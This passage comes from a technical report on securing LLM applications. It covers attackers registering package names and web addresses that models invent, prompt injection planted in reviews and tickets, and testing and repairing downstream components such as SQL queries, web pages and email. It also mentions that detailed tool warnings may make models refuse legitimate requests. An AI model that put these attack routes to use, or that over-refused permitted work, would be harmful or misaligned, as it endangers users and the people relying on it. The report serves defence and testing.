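- One, the only registration among the published names, was also empty.
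- The other 22 contained files that Churilov didn't inspect, so they could be anything from an attack to a legitimate new project.

There is one confirmed malicious registration of a name that models were inventing at the time, and it isn't known whether the attacker got the name from a model.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware. These packages once existed, so the names aren't strictly inventions, and a model may have picked them up from text written at the time. Churilov calls them natural targets for attackers. That description seems to fit the ten Python names better than the 13 npm ones, because npm keeps placeholders under those 13. Socket reviewed a similar placeholder on the earlier list and judged that attackers couldn't exploit the name.

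None of these accounts identifies anyone who installed malware because a model had invented the package's name. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because the victim's records would show an ordinary installation and there might be no surviving copy of the conversation in which the model suggested the name.

### Invented web addresses

The same method works for web addresses. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this version phantom squatting. *Phantom Squatting* gives the example of a coding assistant that makes up a plausible address for a company's benefits portal. An attacker could register that address before anyone visits it.

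Unit 42 asked two models for addresses connected with 913 well-known brands. The 685,339 queries produced 2.1 million addresses, of which more than 13,229 (about 0.6%) were confirmed as malicious, according to results quoted in KnowBe4's *Attackers Exploit AI Hallucinations to Send Users to Phishing Sites* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Palo Alto Networks warns about ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) reports that the models also invented about 250,000 domains that nobody had registered yet.

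The 13,229 addresses are weaker evidence than the package figures that attackers sample models, but stronger evidence of danger, because a user who followed one would have reached a malicious site. An attacker could have registered a convincing domain years ago to fool people, and the model could have generated the same name because it was plausible or because it appeared in the training data. To show that a model produced a name before anyone registered it, a researcher has to record the date of the output and then watch for a registration, as Churilov did for packages. Even then, the attacker may have thought of the name independently.

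TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI tools could be putting users at risk* reports earlier work by Netcraft, an internet security company, which found that a plain request for a brand's login page could produce an unsafe answer. Netcraft expects models to invent more addresses for smaller brands because models are trained on less text about them.

### Checking whether a package exists, and since when

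The simplest defence is to look up every name in the registry before installing it. This catches names that nobody has registered, but the installer would have failed on those anyway. Once an attacker has registered a name, it passes the check and the installer downloads the malware. The check is more useful earlier, when a developer saves a model's answer in documentation or a skill file, because it can stop a false name from spreading before an attacker registers it.

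Raj and Sahu's checker flagged 179 package names in the answers of two Llama models. About half of them already existed on PyPI, so an existence check would have passed them. The checker flagged these with a classifier that relies mainly on the number of maintainers and whether the package links to a GitHub page. Those features don't prove malice, and some of the flagged packages may be abandoned or just small.

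A checker that automatically treats the import name `cv2` as another name for `opencv-python` would approve a malicious package that an attacker had published as `cv2`. Raj and Sahu therefore consult their table of import names only if the registry has no package under the original name. If there is one, the classifier examines that package.

A check on age addresses the attacker's need to register the name after discovering it. Hillah and colleagues flag packages that are less than 180 days old and have only one release, no author or almost no description. For a new package without an author, they start with a 30% probability that it is a problem, which they describe as engineering judgement. They express this as a Beta(3, 7) distribution, which is equivalent to having already seen three bad packages and seven good ones. If reviewers then find s bad packages and f good ones among those flagged,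 the estimate becomes

(3 + s) / (10 + s + f)

One false alarm lowers the estimate from 30% to 27%, and 20 false alarms in a row lower it to 10%. A company can therefore start with a guess and correct it from its own experience.

In the test, this rule flagged two packages that existence checks had passed. The researchers don't claim that either is malicious, so the test shows only that the rule finds new, poorly documented packages. An attacker can fill in the author field in seconds. Age is harder to fake, but an attacker can register a name and wait. A strict age limit would also block legitimate new packages.

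### Approved lists and reserved names

An installer with an approved package list accepts only packages that someone has reviewed, so it rejects an invented name whether or not an attacker has registered it. Like the calculator that accepts only numbers and arithmetic signs, it works however often the model is wrong. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt and note that they need constant updating. They also warn against using the registry as the list, since an attacker can add a package to it at any time.

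For repositories, Spira and colleagues suggest making the assistant search for a project before it downloads anything, and enforcing this in the download tool so the model can't skip the search. But a search can return an attacker's copy, so the tool still needs a way to confirm the owner. They also propose that platforms stop different owners from using the same repository name. This would be very disruptive on GitHub, where people routinely copy a project under its original name to work on it.

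Registries can protect everyone at once by blocking a name from registration or reserving it themselves. Reserving all 205,474 names that Spracklen and colleagues found would be excessive, and a new model would soon invent others. But models repeat some names, which helps registries as well as attackers. In Churilov's data, the 104 shared names account for 42% of the mentions of invented names, so blocking about 100 names could remove a large part of the risk for those five models. A registry would have to repeat the sampling as new models appear, which might cost about $1,000 each time.

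### Making models invent fewer names

Model developers can also try to stop models from inventing package names. Spracklen and colleagues tested several ways to do this on two open models. The table gives the share of package names that were invented.

| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Model checks its own names | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Names of relevant real packages in the prompt | 12.2% | 13.4% |
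| Further training on valid answers | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Further training worked best, but it cut the share of problems DeepSeek solved in a standard programming test from 51.4% to 25.3%. Having CodeLlama check its own package names had almost no effect, since it tends to call any package valid.

Adding real package names to the prompt is the most practical of these methods for an application's developer, who usually can't retrain the model. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reports that this reduced package hallucination from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models. Three other ways of choosing the model's next word increased it.

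*PackMonitor* (2026) describes a tool that monitors package names as the model writes them, aiming to eliminate invented ones entirely. Any such tool depends on its list of valid names. If the list comes straight from the registry, an attacker's package counts as valid as soon as it appears there. Churilov raises the same problem for methods that use the registry to train a model to avoid invented names, since the training would treat any name an attacker registered early as correct.

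A lower rate also may not reduce risk proportionately. If a method removes the names that a model produces only once but leaves the ones it repeats, the rate could fall by half with almost no effect on an attacker. Studies of these defences would be more informative if they also reported how many of the most frequent names remain.

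## How developers can test for chained failures

Developers testing their own application have its source code, its logs and permission to break a copy of it. They can therefore test the model and the downstream component separately. In a component test, the tester passes a fixed hostile output straight to the component. In a whole-path test, the tester types a message or plants content, and the real model generates the output.

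A component test gives the same result each time, whichever model the application uses. It needs no paid model calls, so an ordinary fuzzer can try a very large number of generated outputs overnight. A whole-path test measures how often the current model, with the current prompt, produces output that a component mishandles. This rate helps a developer decide how urgent a repair is, but it can change with the next model update.

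A component that fails its own test needs repair even if no whole-path trial has caused harm, because the application is then safe only as long as the model produces no harmful output. The whole path can also fail even when every component passes its own test. When the chatbot in Pedro and colleagues' job marketplace gave its false answer about jobs, the database had run a permitted query and the page had displayed plain text, so component tests would have found nothing wrong.

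### Finding everything that receives the output

Developers start testing by listing every place the model's output goes. *AI Output Handling Testing*, a guide from the security-testing company AppSec Labs, lists the interface, downstream services, logs, notifications and generated documents. Logs are easy to overlook because writing to them has no immediate effect. But if an employee later opens the log in a browser-based viewer that displays it unsafely, a script in the log may run with the employee's access rights, which are probably wider than the customer's. Similarly, a spreadsheet program may treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula.

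People can also copy output into another program themselves. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Insecure Output Handling* warns about users who paste generated text into admin consoles, scripts or terminals. A developer can't test every place where a user might paste something, but the tests should cover commands that a support team routinely copies from the assistant.

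Developers can find most components that use the model's output by reading the code that follows each model call, but they can miss those that read stored output later. To look for these, they can have the model include a unique nonsense word in its replies, use a test copy of the application for a while, and then search every database table, log, mailbox and document for the word.

### Writing properties and building a copy

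For each consumer, the tester defines a property that the application must never violate, whatever the model writes. The property should be specific enough for a program to check, such as "A session belonging to one customer never returns another customer's orders," rather than a vague one such as "The database is secure." It should also state who is allowed to do what.

The tests need an isolated copy of the application with invented customers and orders. A program that stores messages without delivering them can replace the mail server, and a firewall can block all outside connections except the one to the model. The copy should have the same permissions as the real application. If the test database is read-only but the real one isn't, an attack that deletes a table will fail in the test but work on the real application.

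The tester also has to reset the copy between trials, or one trial may affect the next. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists persistent state among the things agents add to ordinary generative AI systems. An assistant with memory needs a separate group of trials in which the tester plants text in one session and makes an ordinary request in a later one.

Each trial gets its own harmless marker so that the tester can trace an effect to the input that caused it. Deliberately breaking the copy of the application before the main test is a useful way to check that the oracle works. If the tester switches off the check on email recipients and the oracle still reports no failures, a clean result in the main test is not evidence that the application is safe.

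### A test plan for a support assistant

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers customers on a web page, looks up their orders and emails them a summary. The test plan might begin with these properties:

| Consumer | Property | Harmless marker | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Text from the model never runs as a script | A script that only changes the page's title | Read the title in an automated browser |
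| Database | The assistant reads only the current customer's orders and changes nothing | An invented order belonging to another test customer | Inspect the returned rows and compare the tables before and after |
| Email | Messages go only to the customer's registered address | A second test address | Read the recipients in the stored mail |

The component test for the email function could look like this:

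```python
for output in fixed_outputs:
    outbox.clear()
    send_reply(output, customer=test_customer)
    assert outbox.recipients() <= {test_customer.email}
```

The list `fixed_outputs` contains possible model outputs, such as a reply with a second recipient, an address in the subject field, or missing fields. The last line fails if anyone except the test customer receives a message. A function that never sends anything would pass this test, so the tester also needs to include some ordinary outputs and check that those messages arrive.

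For the whole-path test, the tester writes 40 seeds based on the assistant's actual tasks. Ten might involve the web page, ten the database, ten the email function, and ten a combination of these, such as looking up an order and emailing a summary. The tester enters half of the seeds through the message box and plants the rest in product reviews or old support tickets, which the assistant reads while handling an ordinary request.

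Each seed has four variations: a shorter version, a longer one, a translation, and one that moves the marker to another part of the text. The tester runs the original and each variation five times, in a new conversation each time. For 40 seeds, this makes 40 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 trials.

The test program records a trace of each trial, including the model's exact version, the full prompt, the raw output, the arguments after parsing and what the component did with them. If a seed never reaches its component, the trace shows where it stopped, and the tester can repair the prompt as ChainFuzzer does. The traces also show how many trials reached each component. If only 300 of the 1,000 trials led to an email, the tester has tested the email function only 300 times.

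### What 1,000 clean trials show

Suppose none of the 1,000 trials violates a property. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. If customers use the assistant a million times, that still allows up to 3,000 failures.

Even this limit is too optimistic, because it treats all 1,000 trials as independent. The test has only 200 distinct inputs, which come from 40 seeds.

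| What counts as an independent trial | Number | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Each distinct input | 200 | 1.5% |
| Each seed | 40 | 7% |

The limit of 1.5% would be right if every run of an input gave the same result, and 7% if every variation of a seed did too. The right limit is probably somewhere in between, and data from real attacks suggest how little repeated runs add. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (July 2026) tested 792 attack prompts, and its percentages are consistent with three trials per prompt, or 2,376 in total. In one version, where the model had to re-examine each tool call for risks, the attack succeeded in 52 trials, which came from only 25 prompts.

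Running each prompt once would have found about 17 of the 25 on average, so running every prompt twice more added about eight. Using those extra runs on new prompts would have found about 35. A prompt that fails once is likely to fail again, so repeat runs mostly give the tester information they already have.

If repeats were worth the same in the support assistant's test, five runs of one input would find fewer failing inputs than single runs of two different inputs. The 1,000 trials would then count as fewer than 400, and the limit would be about 0.8% or higher. Running 1,000 different inputs once each, preferably from more than 40 seeds, would be a better use of the same budget. Repeats are more useful afterwards, for measuring how often a known failure occurs or retrying inputs that came close to causing one.

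Developers can't convert any of these limits into a number of attacks, because an attacker will concentrate on whatever works. The million uses in the example mainly show how small a sample 1,000 trials is.

### What garak, PyRIT and promptfoo check

Developers can use the open-source tools garak, PyRIT and promptfoo to generate or run large numbers of test inputs, rather than write the whole test program themselves. The Mozilla.ai blog post *What do you mean by AI testing...?* explains that such tools send unusual inputs to a model, or to the application around it, and evaluate the output. Scanners typically come with attacks for known categories of risk, and developers can add their own.

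garak, from Nvidia, pairs "probes", which supply the inputs, with "detectors", which examine the replies. PyRIT, from Microsoft, has "scorers" for the same purpose and can adapt its messages over several turns. promptfoo runs test cases from a configuration file and compares each response with the developer's assertions.

Their usual checks are therefore based only on the model's text. These work for some failures, such as invented package names, which garak has its own probes for. They provide weak evidence about the support assistant, because a reply can contain a script that the page harmlessly displays as text, and the assistant can email a stranger without mentioning it in its reply.

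Developers can fill this gap by extending any of the three tools with code. For example, a custom assertion in promptfoo could open the test mailbox after each trial and fail if it finds a second recipient. The tool then provides the inputs and keeps the records. The developer still has to supply the isolated copy, the checks at the sink and the properties, since none of the tools can determine by itself which customer is allowed to see which order.

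OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, first published in November 2025, is a set of test instructions, not a program. Its test of unsafe outputs, AITG-APP-05, is the closest match for chained failures. According to mastepanoski, in *owasp-ai-testing*, a summary written for AI agents to follow, this test covers scripts in web pages, SQL queries, shell commands, and web addresses that make a server send requests. (The summary gives the guide's total as 44 tests, but its own numbering and the guide's files both come to 32.)

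The summary lists three signs of failure for AITG-APP-05: the output contains executable code, a downstream system runs the model's commands, or an injected script appears in the interface. The first would flag any working coding assistant, and the second would flag any application designed to run generated commands. A tester therefore needs to combine these signs with a property specifying what the application may run and for whom. A separate test, AITG-APP-06, checks whether an agent exceeds its permissions, including by combining several minor actions into a harmful one.

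A report from any of these tools should list what the tool didn't test. Respan, which sells automated attack tests, advises labelling untested categories as untested rather than passed. It also suggests sorting tests by the access they need, because a tool that can only converse with an agent can't examine how the developer built the agent. For example, a developer who scans the support assistant through its chat window might learn nothing about the logs.

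### Repairing the component

Suppose the support assistant's database test fails because the application inserts the model's text directly into a query:

```python
db.execute("SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = '" + order_id + "'")
```

If `order_id` contains a quotation mark, the database may treat the rest of the text as part of the command. A parameterised query sends the command and the values separately:

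```python
db.execute(
    "SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?",
    (order_id, session.customer_id),
)
```

The database now treats `order_id` as a value, whatever characters it contains. The repaired code also takes the customer's number from the login session, because if the model supplied that number, a correctly parameterised query could still return someone else's order.

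OWASP recommends parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output. But parameters can hold only values, so they don't help if the model writes the whole query, as in the job marketplace. In that case, the developer has to restrict what the query can do. The assistant could use a database account that can read only a view of the current customer's orders, and Pedro and colleagues' `SELECT`-only parser could provide a second check.

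Output for a web page needs encoding, which replaces characters that have a special meaning with harmless equivalents. HTML encoding turns "<" into "&lt;", so the browser displays the character instead of starting a tag. The right encoding depends on the destination, so the component should encode the text just before using it, when the destination is certain. HTML encoding doesn't make text safe in a shell command or remove a line break from an email header.

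If the assistant's replies contain formatting, encoding everything would remove it, so the page can instead use a sanitiser that allows a short list of formatting tags and removes the rest. OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy, which tells the browser which scripts a page may run and which addresses it may contact. This can limit the damage if the sanitiser misses something.

The email function can use an even tighter allowlist. It can take the recipient from the customer's account and let the model choose one of a few approved templates, with the order number as the only variable. The assistant can then no longer write a personal apology, but a hostile output can't add a recipient or a link.

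Some applications have to run code that the model writes, so they would not work if its output were limited to an allowlist of simple values. A sandbox can keep that code away from other customers' files and the internal network. The tester should include the sandbox in the component tests, since AgentFuzz reports escapes from several sandboxes.

Least privilege limits the damage if everything else fails. Respan's summary of OWASP's 2026 list recommends that trusted code, not the model, hold the credentials, with only the permissions each operation needs. A separate policy check should re-examine every privileged call just before it runs. In the support assistant, the code that looks up orders should have no permission to change them.

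### Why a rule in the prompt is weaker

A rule telling the model never to write scripts or reveal other customers' orders can make these outputs rarer, and is much quicker to add than a change to the component. But the developer's rule and the attacker's text reach the model in the same prompt. OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection, as reported by Respan, notes that there is no clean equivalent to a parameterised query, which keeps commands separate from data in a database. Changing the component can make a harmful output harmless even if the model still produces it.

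Rules in the prompt are still worth having, especially against false answers, which a component may be unable to recognise. But they shouldn't be the database's only protection.

The best evidence for written instructions comes from the July 2026 study of tool descriptions, which found 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. Of these vulnerabilities, 43 (81%) were taint-style flaws. Models read tool descriptions when deciding which tool to call, but only 7% of the 1,856 tools examined had descriptions containing any security guidance.

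They then built SpellSmith, a defence that leaves the server's code unchanged. It estimates from a tool's name, description and inputs which kinds of attack are likely, and adds a warning to the description. The warning names the dangerous operation, the inputs that an attacker might control, and the requests the model should refuse. As a second defence, the model has to check each call against the user's request before making it. The table shows the share of trials in which an attack succeeded, with GPT-4o as the model:

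| Tool description | Without the self-check | With the self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong kind of flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| SpellSmith's warning | 6.69% | 0.04% |

With both defences, one of the 792 prompts succeeded, apparently in one of its three trials. The self-check provides most of the protection, since it works better with the original descriptions than SpellSmith's warning does without the self-check.

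Surprisingly, a warning about the wrong kind of flaw worked much better than a correct but general one. A detailed warning may simply make the model more cautious about everything, in which case the model could also refuse legitimate requests. The evaluation doesn't measure how often this happened, so a model that refused every call would score a perfect 0%.

Unlike AgentVigil's prompts in its second search, the benchmark's prompts also don't adapt to the defence. SpellSmith could therefore do much worse against an attacker who can experiment. A tool description only affects models that read it, so it does nothing against someone who can call the tool directly.

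SpellSmith is still a reasonable temporary measure, because a new description takes minutes and can protect an application whose developer has no access to the server's code. By contrast, the average repair to a server changed about 204 lines in three or four files, and fixed flaws took an average of 37 days to repair. Four of 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable. That share isn't comparable with SpellSmith's 0.04%, which counts successful trials with a fixed set of prompts rather than flaws that somebody could still exploit. The paper's claim of "comparable effectiveness" may wrongly suggest that the two figures can be compared.

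### Testing a repair

Ma and colleagues used component tests to check whether coding agents can repair the flaws in LiLCVE. For each flaw, they wrote variants of the published attack that exploit the same underlying mistake. They kept a variant only if it worked on the vulnerable version of the software and the official repair blocked it.

They also wrote functionality tests, which had to pass on both versions. The 116 flaws have 429 security tests and 411 functionality tests, or between three and four of each per flaw on average. A repair counted as successful only if the software built correctly and passed every test.

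The researchers discarded any variant that still worked after the official repair, so their tests can't show that an official repair is incomplete. That makes sense for comparing coding agents, but developers who have just repaired a flaw should keep these variants, because they are the most important result.

The researchers paired five repair tools, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with four models, for 20 configurations. On average, these repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need a model, 10.8 percentage points below their rate on the 75 conventional flaws in the same kind of software. The paper also reports a 15.5-point gap with conventional software in general, but that comparison is weaker because most of the scores behind it come from benchmarks of ordinary bug fixing.

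The average hides large differences between the classes of flaw. Adding up the results of all 20 configurations gives these totals:

| What happens to the model's output | Successful repairs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The application runs it as code | 135 of 400 | 34% |
| A database executes it | 16 of 132 | 12% |
| It selects or controls a tool | 12 of 116 | 10% |
| An interface displays it | 5 of 64 | 8% |
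| A parser or callback interprets it | 33 of 60 | 55% |

The figures in the last two rows are very rough because they come from only four and three flaws. The results for generated code are more reliable. Ma and colleagues suggest that these flaws are easier because the dangerous call, such as `eval`, is in one obvious place. The agent can find and restrict it without understanding the rest of the application.

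The flaws that need a model may also be harder to fix because their repairs are larger. Their official repairs changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for the conventional flaws. Adjusted for differences between repair configurations, the odds of success were 42% lower for flaws that need a model. With all the researchers' controls, the odds were only about 22% lower, and the paper gives no margin of error for that figure. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in language, severity or age.

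With OpenHands, GPT-4o repaired three of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 22. Newer models have come out since, so the overall repair rate of 25.8% probably understates what the best coding agents can do now.

How the repairs failed may be a more lasting finding. Of the 571 failed attempts, 219 produced a patch that kept the application working but left at least one attack possible. Another 120 blocked every attack but broke a legitimate function. Together, these make up 72.3% of the failed patches, or about half of all the patches the agents wrote. A developer who ran only the functionality tests would have accepted the 219 vulnerable patches, and one who ran only the security tests would have accepted the 120 broken ones.

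One broken patch was for LlamaIndex, which ran model-written SQL in a SQLite database. SQLite's ATTACH command could create files anywhere the application had permission to write. The coding agent blocked the command by searching queries for its name, which also rejected harmless queries containing the word "attach". The official repair uses SQLite's permission system to deny the operation itself, regardless of how the query is worded.

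In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, the model's replies could contain scripts that ran in the user's browser. The agent added encoding to the code that prepares new messages, which blocked three of the attack variants. But messages that the application had already formatted skipped this code, so another variant still worked. The official fix restores sanitisation at the point of display, which every message passes through.
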